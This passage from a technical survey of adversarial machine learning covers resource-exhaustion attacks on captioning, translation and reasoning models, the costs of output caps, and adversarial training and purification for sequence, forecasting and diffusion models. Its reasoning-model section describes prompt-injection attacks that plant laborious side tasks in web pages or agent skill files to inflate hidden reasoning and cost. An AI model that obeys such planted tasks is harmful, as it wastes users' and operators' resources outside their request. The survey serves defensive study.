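Suppose a model ends its caption with the same probability $p$ at every step. The average length is then $1/p$, so lowering $p$ from 0.1 to 0.002 stretches the average caption from 10 tokens to 500. The attacker can therefore minimise the average probability of the end-of-sequence token,

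$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\mathrm{end}}(x+\delta),$$

with PGD and the usual perturbation budget.

Lowering the probability of the end-of-sequence token works poorly by itself, because each token depends on the ones before it. Almost any captioning model will stop after a complete caption such as "a dog on a beach", so the attacker also has to change the caption's words. *NICGSlowDown* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2022) does this by lowering the scores of the words that the model would otherwise choose.

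The models that Gao and colleagues attacked pick words at random from their probabilities, so an attack has no fixed sentence to steer away from. Their attack uses one loss to suppress the end-of-sequence token, another to make the probabilities more even at each step, and a third to make the hidden states more varied along the sequence. On BLIP-2, the end-of-sequence loss alone lengthened captions from 9 tokens to 119. The loss that evens out the probabilities reached 140 on its own, so disrupting the sentence appears to matter as much as suppressing its end. All three losses together reached 227.

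### Translators

Shumailov and colleagues' attack worked far better on translation models than on classifiers. It searches for any text of a given number of characters that makes the model use as much energy as possible, rather than perturbing an existing sentence, so the input length takes the place of the perturbation budget. The search needs no gradients. It measures the energy or time that each candidate takes, then recombines and mutates the tenth that took the most.

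Such texts increase computation in two ways. Translation models split unfamiliar words into more tokens, so one typing error can turn a 16-letter word from four tokens into seven. The translation can also become very long. On four Transformer translation models, the most energy-intensive 15-character texts used 4.3 to 30.8 times as much energy on a graphics processor as ordinary text. In the most extreme case, energy use rose from 28 joules to 875.

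Processing random characters took 1.4 to 2.8 times as much energy as processing ordinary text of the same length. Texts that Shumailov and colleagues built using one machine translator increased energy use 1.8 to 2.8 times on three others. An attacker who cannot query the victim model therefore gains little over using random characters.

Querying also works on commercial systems. Against Microsoft's Azure translation service, the search found 50-character texts that took up to 6 seconds to translate, compared with 1 millisecond for ordinary ones, and produced translations thousands of characters long. This 6,000-fold slowdown is probably inflated, because ordinary sentences took at least 50 milliseconds on the researchers' own graphics processor, and they suspected that Azure was reusing stored translations. Measured against 50 milliseconds, the slowdown is 120-fold.

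### Captions

Chen and colleagues altered photographs to make four captioning models run longer. All four used attention over the image; two had LSTM decoders and two had plain recurrent decoders. With an $\ell_2$ budget, the attack increased the number of decoder steps by 434% and 484% for the LSTMs and by 409% and 481% for the plain recurrent networks. An ordinary PGD attack, which aims to produce wrong captions, increased it by at most 87%.

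The largest increase, 483.86%, means the model ran for 5.8 times as many steps. The operator's limit was 60 tokens, so if normal captions were about 10 tokens long, an attack that always reached the limit would produce about this increase. The increase also did not change when Chen and colleagues changed one of the attack's settings a hundredfold, which suggests that the attack did always reach the limit. If so, the figure depends more on the operator's limit than on the attack's strength.

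Under an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation budget of about 8/255, the two LSTMs took 354% and 380% more steps, and the two plain recurrent networks took 271% and 115% more. Each of the four models also had a different image encoder, so the smaller increases may not mean that plain recurrent networks are more robust.

Gao and colleagues attacked larger vision-language models with a budget of 8/255, 1,000 PGD steps and a limit of 512 tokens. The table gives averages for 1,000 photographs.

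| Model | Tokens, clean → altered | Seconds, clean → altered | Joules, clean → altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10 → 319 | 0.21 → 5.13 | 10 → 407 |
| BLIP-2 | 9 → 227 | 0.39 → 7.97 | 16 → 322 |
| InstructBLIP | 64 → 140 | 2.97 → 6.15 | 152 → 316 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45 → 321 | 10.39 → 67.14 | 330 → 2,113 |

The reported 7.87-fold increase in length is the ratio of the two overall averages. The ratios for individual models range from 2.2 for InstructBLIP to 32 for BLIP. Random noise of the same size barely changed the lengths.

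All these attacks are white-box. Anyone who reads the captions will notice that something is wrong. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, BLEU scores fell almost to zero, and the share of objects named in BLIP's captions that were not in the picture rose from 11% to 80%.

### Reasoning models

Since late 2024, many language models have written out long reasoning before they answer. Providers often hide this reasoning from users but charge for it by the token. An attacker can therefore lengthen the hidden reasoning and leave the visible answer intact.

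*Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) used gradients to do this. Adding an optimised string to the end of school maths problems raised one model's average reasoning length from 574 to 1,914 tokens without lowering its accuracy. The attack in *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) needs neither gradients nor control over the user's question. The attacker plants a laborious but harmless side task in a web page or file that the model will consult. The model works through the task and then answers the user's question as usual. The table gives the results for OpenAI's o1.

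| Kind of question | Hidden tokens, clean | Hidden tokens, attacked | Ratio | Accuracy, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short encyclopedia passages | 160 | 7,440 | 46 | 100% → 100% |
| General facts | 570 | 7,150 | 13 | 91% → 95% |
| Locating objects in a story | 720 | 7,320 | 10 | 34% → 30% |
| Assigning people to teams | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6 | 56% → 64% |
| Murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 | 74% → 72% |

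The side task adds between 6,400 and 7,300 tokens in every row, so the 46-fold increase is due more to how few tokens the original question needed than to the strength of the attack. Across nine models, accuracy mostly moved by a few points in either direction. The largest fall was 14 points, for Claude 3.7 on the murder mysteries.

Newer models were no better at resisting the same attack. Without it, o3-mini and GPT-5 both used about 560 hidden tokens; under attack, o3-mini used 2,180 and GPT-5 used 3,610. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. At the $50 per million tokens that Kumar and colleagues quote for Fable 5, an attacked question costs about 20 cents, which is trivial for one user but not for a free service that answers millions of questions.

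Attackers can also target coding agents, which cost more to run because they read many files and take many steps. Kumar and colleagues poisoned skill files, the instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job, by adding a side task. Hidden reasoning rose 12.7-fold in OpenCode, 4.3-fold in Codex and 2.8-fold in Claude Code. The researchers conclude that Claude Code is the most robust, but it wrote extra program files to solve the side task, and these count as ordinary output rather than hidden reasoning. In total, each agent used roughly 7,000 to 9,000 more tokens than before, and every program still passed its tests.

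*SkillBloat* (2026) optimised malicious skill files to make models run longer, and raised total token use by an average of 5.4 to 10.2 times, depending on the agent and model. The cost of one very simple job rose from $0.21 to $5.41.

The attacker may also be the user if the service has a flat fee or a free tier. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) reports prompts that cause 6.5 to 7 times as much reasoning as benign questions, but only 1.56 times as much as problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, which anyone may legitimately send. A provider can limit how often each user sends requests, but *ThinkTrap* (2025) points out that a slow, steady stream of long-running requests still gets through.

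### What a cap costs

In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues proposed limiting the time or energy a model can use on each input. Before releasing the model, the operator measures how much ordinary inputs use and sets a cut-off. An input that exceeds it returns an error, so an attacker cannot make a request use more than the cut-off allows. If ordinary outputs average $\bar N$ tokens and the cut-off is $M$ tokens, an attack can lengthen the average output by a factor of at most $M/\bar N$.

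A cap of 60 tokens would rarely cut off a real caption, since the longest one in the training data of Chen and colleagues had 53. In the BLIP example, captioning the attacked picture would then take about 1 second instead of 8.

Reasoning has no comparable natural length. In the tests for *ReasoningBomb*, simple factual questions took an average of 1,222 reasoning tokens and the competition problems took 12,338. A cap of 20,000 tokens leaves room for most hard problems but lets an attacker make the reasoning on a simple question 16 times as long. A cap of 5,000 reduces that to four times, but it cuts the model off before it answers a typical competition problem, and the user may still pay for the 5,000 hidden reasoning tokens.

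Token limits can make these attacks less effective, but they can also prevent legitimate work on long documents and large programs. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) found a version of Llama 3.1 with a limit of 8,192 tokens much harder to slow down than other models, but warns that such limits rule out tasks like analysing a whole code repository. In *SkillBloat*, output caps weakened the attack but also stopped some agents from finishing their work. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), which describes a budgeting scheme for agents, reports a similar trade-off. The scheme cut token use only from 221,000 to 189,000 against one kind of attack.

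Instead of imposing a cap, operators can try to detect attacks and leave other users unaffected. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) explains that a cap is still attractive because attackers can optimise against a detector's mistakes, whereas the operator alone determines how much a cap affects legitimate users. Three commercial and open-source filters for malicious prompts flagged none of the side tasks that Kumar and colleagues planted.

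Rewriting the retrieved text before the model reads it worked better than the paper suggests. Against the simpler attack, which had increased the token count sixfold, rewriting brought the count down to half its normal level. Against the version woven into the surrounding text, a 1.5-fold increase remained. Accuracy was 50% and 40% in these tests, compared with 60% with no attack or defence. The paper does not report how much rewriting lowers accuracy when there is no attack, which is the situation most users would be in.

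A softer cap on length avoids cutting answers off mid-sentence. *PD3F* (2025) raises the score of the end-of-sequence token as the output nears a set length, so the model ends its answer on its own. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) uses attention patterns to distinguish useful reflection from excessive reflection and loops, and intervenes only in the last two cases. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* that most methods for shortening reasoning aim to save money on ordinary requests, and few have been tested against an attacker.

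Turning down a model's reasoning effort, a setting some providers offer, does not replace a cap. At o1's low setting, the attack by Kumar and colleagues still raised hidden reasoning from 350 tokens to 4,940. They suggest setting the budget from the user's question alone, before the model reads any outside text. A task planted in that text could then not raise the budget, and a hard question would still get a large one. They have not tested this, and it would not stop a malicious user, because that user writes the question.

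## Adversarial training outside feedforward classifiers

Adversarial training requires an attack on the current model at every step and the correct output for each attacked input. Both are easy to get for an image classifier, because PGD generates the attack and a slightly altered picture of a frog still shows a frog. For other models, one of these requirements is harder to meet. Text is discrete, so it has no equivalent of a small pixel change. Forecasting models have no agreed perturbation budget, and a diffusion model's correct output changes whenever its input does.

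### Perturbing word vectors

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, got around the discreteness of text by perturbing an LSTM's word embeddings instead of its words. Let $s$ be the embeddings of a whole review, joined into one long vector. The perturbation is a single gradient step of fixed length,

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_s L}{\|\nabla_s L\|_2},$$

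and the LSTM learns to classify both $s$ and $s+\delta$ correctly. A network could cheat by making all its embeddings very long, so that a step of length $\epsilon$ no longer matters. To prevent this, they rescale the embeddings to have mean 0 and variance 1.

A second version, virtual adversarial training, drops the label. It penalises any difference between the model's output on the clean review and its output on the perturbed one:

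$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(\cdot|s)\,\|\,p(\cdot|s+\delta)\big].$$

Because virtual adversarial training needs no labels, the LSTM could also learn from 50,000 unlabelled film reviews. The error rate on ordinary test reviews fell from 7.39% to 6.21% with adversarial training and to 5.91% with virtual adversarial training. Replacing the optimised perturbations with random ones gave 7.20% and 6.78% respectively, so choosing the worst direction helped.

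Miyato and colleagues' adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy. They say the method is "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because the perturbed embedding does not match any word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. They did not test it against attacks that use real words, and the distances between embeddings suggest it would give little direct protection. After rescaling, a typical 256-dimensional embedding has a length of about 16, and the similarity they report puts "good" and "bad" roughly 14 apart before adversarial training. Their standard budget limits the total perturbation across a whole review to 5, which is less than the distance of that single swap.

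Adversarial training moved "bad" from the third-nearest neighbour of "good" to the 19th. The two words had been close because they appear in similar sentences. An attacker who replaces words with their nearest neighbours would therefore reverse the meaning less often, making the attack fairer but not necessarily weaker.

### Five sequence models on small photographs

For continuous inputs, the original adversarial training method applies unchanged to recurrent models. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested whether it works as well on these models as on feedforward classifiers. They fed CIFAR-10 images to small four-layer networks one pixel at a time, as sequences of 1,024 steps, and trained with ten-step PGD at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

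Four of the five networks were SSMs without attention: S4, Mamba, DSS (a version of S4 with a simpler, diagonal state matrix) and S5 (in which all input channels feed a single shared state). The fifth, Mega, combines a simple SSM with the attention mechanism of a transformer.

They also trained every network with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that separates accuracy from stability:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x+\delta)\big]\Big].$$

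The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second is the same comparison as in virtual adversarial training, weighted by $\beta$. The table gives percentage accuracy at the checkpoint that did best against ten-step PGD.

| Model | Ordinary training: clean | PGD training: clean | PGD training: AutoAttack | TRADES: clean | TRADES: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 78.8 | 64.7 | 30.9 | 63.9 | 30.6 |
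| DSS | 76.0 | 64.9 | 31.7 | 65.1 | 32.6 |
| S5 | 70.3 | 53.9 | 28.9 | 57.7 | 26.6 |
| Mamba | 72.6 | 58.7 | 33.1 | 60.9 | 29.9 |
| Mega | 79.1 | 72.5 | 25.8 | 71.0 | 37.5 |

Without adversarial training, every model scored below 1% under AutoAttack, so the training clearly works. But PGD training lowered the clean accuracy of the four models without attention by 11 to 16 points.

Qi and colleagues conclude that attention gives the best balance between clean and robust accuracy, and that Mega has the highest accuracy under both PGD and AutoAttack. Their table contradicts the second claim. Mega leads with TRADES training, at 37.5%, but comes last with PGD training, at 25.8%, where Mamba comes first. Mega is narrowly ahead again with two faster training methods that reuse gradients. Attention therefore helped under three of the four methods and hurt under the most standard one. Mega also has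 larger feed-forward layers, which may account for part of its lead.

Mega did poorly with PGD training, and much of what it learned was specific to the attack it trained on. It scored 40.5% against that attack, ten-step PGD, nearly 15 points higher than under AutoAttack. For the other four models, the gap was between 3 and 6 points.

This also casts doubt on another of their findings, that attention causes robust overfitting, in which a model keeps improving against attacks on its training pictures while getting worse against attacks on new ones. As training continued, Mega's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 40.5% to 30.7%, but under AutoAttack it fell only from 25.8% to 25.3%, so most of the robustness it seemed to lose had never existed. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, Mega did overfit, and its AutoAttack accuracy fell from 5.9% to 1.1%. But the scores there are too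 low to show much about architecture. The networks had 50 outputs, so one that always gave the same answer would get about 2%, and S4, DSS and S5 got 3.2% to 3.4% with PGD training.

### A defence that learned the attack

PGD training appeared to succeed completely on MNIST, where the perturbation budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. All accuracies are in per cent.

| Model | PGD training: clean | PGD training: ten-step PGD | PGD training: AutoAttack | TRADES: AutoAttack |
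|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 53.26 | 99.92 | 0.26 | 89.01 |
| DSS | 59.87 | 99.95 | 0.62 | 89.46 |
| S5 | 96.95 | 99.92 | 0.65 | 81.15 |
| Mamba | 37.18 | 99.87 | 0.53 | 53.03 |
| Mega | 42.13 | 99.95 | 0.79 | 11.09 |

Testing only with PGD would give over 99% robust accuracy on the digits, far higher than on CIFAR-10, but none of the five models reached 1% under AutoAttack. Their clean accuracy should have raised suspicion, because all five classified PGD-attacked digits more accurately than clean ones. By the end of training, Mamba classified only 9.8% of clean digits correctly.

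Qi and colleagues suggest that the digits contain so little information that the networks fitted misleading features of the attack. The label may be one of those features. PGD uses the true label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation of a 7 can differ systematically from that of a 3, and a budget of 0.3 is large enough to make the pattern visible. A network can then learn to recognise the pattern and ignore the digit. The pattern is absent from clean digits and from digits perturbed in a different way by another attack.

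The inner attack in TRADES compares two outputs without using the label, so it cannot leak the label. That fits the last column, at least for the first three models. But after TRADES training, Mega scored 99.05% under ten-step PGD and only 11.09% under AutoAttack, by far the worst of the five. A network that classified every digit as a 1 would score 11.35%. One of the training methods that needs less compute left all five networks at exactly that accuracy, with or without an attack.

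### Error bounds and adaptive scaling

Why do SSMs gain so little from adversarial training? Qi and colleagues look for the answer in how far a perturbation can move an SSM's outputs. For an SSM with a single stored number, $h_t = a h_{t-1} + b x_t$ and $o_t = c h_t$, run for $T$ steps, their theorem says

$$\mu^2 c_1 (cb)^2\sum_{j=1}^{T}|a|^{j-1}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\,\|o'-o\|_2^2\;\le\; M c_2 (cb)^2\sum_{j=1}^{T}|a|^{j-1}.$$

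Here $o'$ is the output under attack, $\mu$ is the perturbation's mean, $M$ limits the perturbation's mean square, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. They argue that the error of an SSM with fixed parameters can never fall below the left-hand side, which grows with sequence length, so the model cannot benefit much from training.

The lower bound is a weaker obstacle than this suggests, because it depends on $a$, $b$ and $c$, which training changes. It is also zero for any perturbation whose values average to zero, and an attack can easily use one.

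A simpler reason to expect trouble is that a linear rule treats signal and perturbation alike. If training halves $b$, the effects of the perturbation and the image on the output both halve, and the normalisation layer that follows scales both back up. A linear layer can remove a perturbation only where the perturbation and the useful signal lie in different directions.

For Mamba they predict something worse, an explosion of the error. Their argument concerns the weight that a token receives as it enters the state, which for one entry is

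$$\bar b = \frac{e^{a\Delta}-1}{a\Delta}\;\Delta\, b.$$

This weight tends to zero as the step size $\Delta$ approaches zero, so it cannot cause an explosion. They say that dividing by $a\Delta$ makes the weight infinite, but the numerator shrinks at the same rate, so the fraction tends to 1. With $a=-1$ and $\Delta=0.01$, the weight is $0.00995\,b$.

They compared the internal features of clean and attacked images before and after each component. The SSM increased the difference in every model, and more than fortyfold in Mamba after TRADES training. A better explanation than the proof's may be that an attack on Mamba also changes the effective $A$, $B$ and $C$, which depend on the input. In the proof, these are the same for the clean and attacked sequences. A large internal difference need not mean more wrong answers, though, since Mamba had the best AutoAttack score of the five models after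 PGD training.

Linear layers and attention reduced the difference again. After PGD training, Mega's attention removed more than 90% of it on training pictures but only about 60% on test pictures. Qi and colleagues reasoned that attention helps by rescaling the SSM's output depending on what that output is, and that a much simpler component could do the same. Their adaptive scaling module computes

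$$o_t \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(W_1 o_t)\odot o_t + \sigma(W_2 o_t),$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned linear maps and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. The first term turns each output up or down, much like an LSTM gate, and the second shifts it.

With TRADES on CIFAR-10, the best version of the module raised DSS's accuracy from 65.1% to 69.4% on clean images and from 32.6% to 37.6% under AutoAttack. This matched Mega's robust accuracy without using attention, and S4 gained about as much. With PGD training, the same version raised DSS's accuracy against ten-step PGD from 37.3% to 40.7% but lowered its AutoAttack accuracy from 31.7% to 28.5%, the same pattern as Mega on a smaller scale. The module did not fix PGD training on MNIST, and on Tiny-ImageNet it added less than one point under AutoAttack. The experiments lack a control that replaces the module with an ordinary layer of the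 same size, so some of the gain may come from the larger network.

### Training a forecaster against attacks that raise no alarm

For forecasting inputs such as traffic counts or river levels, nobody can judge by eye how large a change is too large. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, replace the perturbation budget with a detector, and the attacker may make any change to past readings that the detector does not flag. The detector is usually a small network that compresses and rebuilds the data, then flags it if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original.

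The forecaster is SpaceTime, a state-space model (SSM) that takes its own predictions back as input. It is first trained on clean data. It is then repeatedly attacked with gradient steps that stop just before they would trigger the alarm, and fine-tuned to predict the true future from the altered past. The correct forecast stays the same because altering the traffic record does not affect the actual traffic.

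The table gives the mean absolute error on three public datasets, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Before: clean | Before: attacked | After: clean | After: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.01206 | 0.06922 | 0.01274 | 0.06549 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 12.06 | 7.35 | 10.10 |
| US births | 379.1 | 380.3 | 366.1 | 367.2 |

On the traffic data, the attack raised the error more than fivefold, and robust training reduced the error under attack by only 5%. On births, the attack added only 0.3% to the error. Training lowered the clean and attacked errors by about 13 each, leaving the gap between them unchanged. On river flow, training cut the error under attack by 16%, but it cut the clean error by 31%, and the attack then added 2.75 to the error instead of 1.44. As with the film reviews, the main gain was better performance on clean data. Anand and Pappas attribute similar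 gains on electricity data to reduced overfitting. Fine-tuning for equally long on clean data would have shown whether the attacks contributed anything.

They also compared detectors on the electricity data, dividing the error under attack by the size of the attack. The ratio was 0.35 after training against the rebuilding detector and 0.39 after training with an ordinary limit on the input, which they call a 10% improvement. The first figure comes from larger attacks, and both include the error of about 46 that the models make without an attack. Counting only the error that the attacks add, the ratios are 0.28 and 0.27, so the advantage disappears. The comparison also omits the score under attack for the model before fine-tuning.

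The training attack was also weak. Anand and Pappas describe a second attack that uses no gradients and no access to the model. A good forecaster is nearly linear in its input, so increasing the past readings by 20% increases the forecast by about 20%. The attacker works out how large an error the alarm tolerates and scales the past readings to match. This attack needs the true future values, which a real attacker would have to guess, but the gradient attack uses them too.

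Against the original models and an alarm based on forecast error, this simple scaling caused 3.8 times as much error as the gradient attack on traffic, 2.4 times on births and 1.4 times on river flow. The gradient attack had evidently failed, perhaps because its steps were too small. The fine-tuned models were trained against the weaker gradient attack, and the comparison does not include their results against scaling.

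Their analysis of the model suggests that keeping its recurrent loops stable would limit the damage from every attack, including those that training never generated. If the network's non-linear parts are ignored, the worst possible error is the largest singular value of the matrix that turns past readings into forecasts. That value can grow exponentially with the length of the history if the encoder's recurrence is unstable, and with the length of the forecast if the loop that feeds predictions back in is unstable. Each unstable loop amplifies errors in the same way as the toy network with $w=1.1$.

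### A denoiser's correct answer moves

A classifier should ignore a small perturbation. A diffusion model's denoiser must not. Its task is to predict the noise $\eta$ in the noisy picture $x_t$. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ to that picture gives

$$x_t+\delta = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\left(\eta+\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\right).$$

To recover the same clean picture, the denoiser must predict the larger noise in the brackets. Suppose one pixel has $\bar\alpha_t=0.75$, so that the noise has weight 0.5, and the noise is 0.4. A perturbation of 0.05 raises the correct prediction to 0.5. A denoiser trained to ignore the perturbation still predicts 0.4, and the sampler then treats the remaining 0.05 as part of the picture. The correct prediction shifts more at lower noise levels, by ten times the perturbation when the noise weight is 0.1.

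Classifiers need invariance, meaning that the output stays the same when the input changes, whereas a denoiser needs equivariance, meaning that the output changes by a matching amount. In *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?*, Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model for invariance by penalising any difference between its predictions for $x_t$ and $x_t+\delta$. On CIFAR-10 the model's FID was 356.9, compared with 7.2 for ordinary training, so its images were useless.

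Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness*, had already built the moving target into the min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\left\|\eta_\theta(x_t+\delta,t)-\eta-\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\right\|_2^2\right].$$

Despite its title, the paper is about generating better samples. During training, a denoiser receives real images with noise added. During generation, it receives its own slightly wrong output from the previous step, and the errors build up. Because these errors are small but unknown, the method trains the denoiser on the worst small error. To save time, it updates the weights and the perturbation from the same backward pass, which made training 2.6 times faster than with PGD.

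The results fit that aim. On CIFAR-10 with ten sampling steps, where each step makes a larger error, FID fell from 22.6 to 15.9, while further ordinary training lowered it only to 21.9. With 50 steps, FID fell less, from 4.6 to 3.3. These tests measure sample quality, and Briglia and colleagues note that the earlier work does not demonstrate resistance to attacks.

One baseline complicates the case against invariance. It adds random noise to the input but leaves the target unchanged, which amounts to training the denoiser to ignore the noise. With 50 steps on ImageNet pictures it did slightly better than adversarial training (3.8 against 4.0), but with five steps on CIFAR-10 it did much worse than unmodified training (47.6 against 38.0). A denoiser can evidently tolerate a little wrong training when the perturbations are random, perhaps because they look like a slightly higher noise level.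 A penalty aimed at the directions in which the denoiser responds most does far more harm.

### Training a diffusion model as a defence

Briglia and colleagues did set out to make diffusion models robust, both to corrupted training data and to attacks. They keep the ordinary loss and add a penalty modelled on TRADES:

$$\big\|\eta_\theta(x_t,t)-\eta\big\|_2^2+\lambda_t\big\|\eta_\theta(x_t+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\delta,\,t)-\big[\eta_\theta(x_t,t)+\delta\big]\big\|_2^2.$$

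Here $\delta$ is measured in units of the noise, so the prediction should move by exactly $\delta$. The second term compares two of the network's predictions, which makes the model respond smoothly. $\delta$ comes from a single gradient-sign step from a random start, and its maximum size shrinks as the picture gets cleaner. Training takes about 2.5 times as long as usual.

When 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images carried strong random noise, the ordinary model learned to reproduce the noise and had an FID of 102.7, compared with 24.8 for the robust model (lower is better). On clean data the ordinary model did better, with an FID of 7.2 compared with 28.7 for the robust model, whose images look smoother and lose background detail. Robust training also worsened FID on clean celebrity faces by a similar amount, from 3.5 to 19.8. Robust classifiers lose accuracy on clean data too, but rarely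 this much.

The attacks altered the partly generated image at some or all of the 1,000 sampling steps. The strongest attack averaged PGD gradients over several random draws. Lower FID is better.

| Share of steps attacked | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 57.6 | 25.9 |
| 50% | 132.7 | 61.2 |
| 75% | 196.0 | 100.2 |
| 100% | 248.6 | 132.6 |

The robust model's FID is about half as high throughout, but its score is better with a quarter of the steps attacked than with no attack (28.7). Either the figures come from different settings, or the attack restores some of the fine texture that the training had smoothed away. If the attack does restore texture, FID is a poor measure of damage here.

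An outsider normally cannot alter the intermediate states of someone else's sampler, and an attacker who could would have easier ways to spoil the picture. Briglia and colleagues present the attack mainly as a tool for analysis. The more realistic case is a photograph that somebody altered before a diffusion model edited it, but the correct prediction is less clear there. If the perturbation counts as noise, the denoiser should include it in its noise prediction so that it is removed. If it counts as part of the photograph, $x_0$ has changed but the noise has not, so the prediction should stay the same. The loss above always treats the perturbation as noise, which would help a forger remove one that an artist added for protection.

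### Policies with a memory

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which chooses an action from each observation, to collect as much reward as possible over time. An attacker who alters a robot's sensor readings can make it take a step that looks harmless but causes a fall later, so a PGD attack on the current action can miss the most damaging attack. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) therefore changes the inner half of the min-max problem by training an adversary alongside the policy, alternating between the two. The paper reports that the learned adversary is much stronger than many earlier attacks.

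It also reports that an LSTM policy, which can use past observations, "can be helpful for robustness". This cautious claim contrasts with the attacks on recurrent models described earlier, which exploited the models' memory.

Both effects are plausible, and which one wins probably depends on how many readings the attacker controls. If a policy acts on the average of its last ten sensor readings, an attacker who shifts one reading by 0.1 moves that average by only 0.01, whereas a policy without memory would receive the full 0.1 shift. An attacker who shifts all ten readings by 0.1 in the same direction moves the average by 0.1, so memory gives no protection. An LSTM could do better than an average by learning how readings normally follow one another and giving less weight to one that does not fit. The attacker would then have to produce a sequence of false readings that agree with one another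 and with the robot's movements.

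## Input purification and certified bounds

Purification defends a classifier without changing it. A generative model regenerates each input, which should remove the perturbation, and the classifier sees only the regenerated version. Adversarial training needs a new recipe for each new kind of model, whereas a purifier does not depend on the classifier, so one purifier could in principle protect a convolutional network, an LSTM or a Transformer. Forgers use the same technique to strip protective perturbations from pictures, but a defender, unlike a forger, faces an attacker who can study the purifier before attacking.

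### Projecting an input onto a GAN's outputs

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, train a GAN on clean images. To classify an input $x$, the defence looks for the latent code whose picture comes closest to it,

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z)-x\|_2^2,$$

and gives the classifier $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$. The search takes 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting codes. A generator trained only on clean digits should be unable to reproduce an adversarial pattern.

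On MNIST, the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.3 cut one classifier's accuracy from 99.7% to 21.7%. When Defense-GAN preprocessed the inputs, accuracy under the same attack was 98.8%. That classifier was trained on the GAN's reconstructions, but in the black-box tests classifiers trained on the original images did about as well. Samangouei and colleagues credit the loop that searches for each reconstruction, since a white-box attacker has to unroll all 200 steps and backpropagate through them. With only 25 steps, accuracy under attack was 94.7%, so they conclude that a longer loop makes the defence stronger.

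A longer loop also makes the gradients worse, and the paper's own results suggest that this weakened the white-box attack. Against the same classifier and with the same budget, accuracy was 91% to 93% under a black-box attack and 98.8% under the white-box attack. The gap was far larger on Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy was 48% to 59% under the black-box attack and 88% under the white-box attack. An attacker with full access can also run the black-box attack, so the white-box figures overstated the defense's robustness.

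Athalye and colleagues avoided the loop by searching among the generator's own outputs:

$$\min_z\; \|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell\big(G(z)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is low when the classifier errs. Any solution is already a picture that the GAN can draw, so a perfect projection would return it unchanged, and the gradient passes through $G$ only once. The attack succeeded on every digit, with changes about 1.5 times as large as an undefended classifier needs. This refutes the idea behind the defence, because adversarial examples exist among the GAN's outputs.

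It did not defeat the actual program, whose imperfect search moves such a picture to a slightly different one. For that they used their backward-pass approximation, here treating the search as if it returned its input:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)},$$

where $g$ is the purifier and $f$ the classifier. Accuracy fell to 55%. What protection remained came from errors in the projection. The same approximation cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, which purifies CIFAR-10 pictures with an autoregressive model, from a claimed 46% to 9%.

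### Adding noise and removing it

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduces DiffPure, which replaces the search with a diffusion model. DiffPure adds noise to the attacked picture up to a chosen level $t^*$, then runs the denoiser back to a clean picture. The noise must be strong enough to remove the perturbation without destroying the object. For CIFAR-10, the paper sets $t^*$ a tenth of the way along the noise schedule.

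With the usual schedule, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on pixels scaled from −1 to 1, where a budget of 8/255 allows changes of about 0.06. The noise is much larger than the perturbation at each pixel, but an adversarial perturbation changes 3,072 values in a coordinated direction. Along that direction, it moves the image by about 3.3, while the noise moves it by only about 0.32. Enough of the perturbation survives for a network, including the denoiser, to react to it.

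The theory does not exclude this. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as noise increases, but not how alike they are at $t^*$. They also bound the distance between the purified image and the clean original by the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the noise. This bound is never smaller than the perturbation, so it cannot guarantee that purification removes any of it.

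The first results were very good. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra data. On ImageNet, at 4/255, one purifier protected three classifiers that had never been trained for robustness:

| Classifier | Best adversarial training | Ordinary classifier with DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 37.9% | 40.9% |
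| WideResNet-50-2 (convolutional) | 39.3% | 44.4% |
| DeiT-S (Transformer) | 35.5% | 43.2% |

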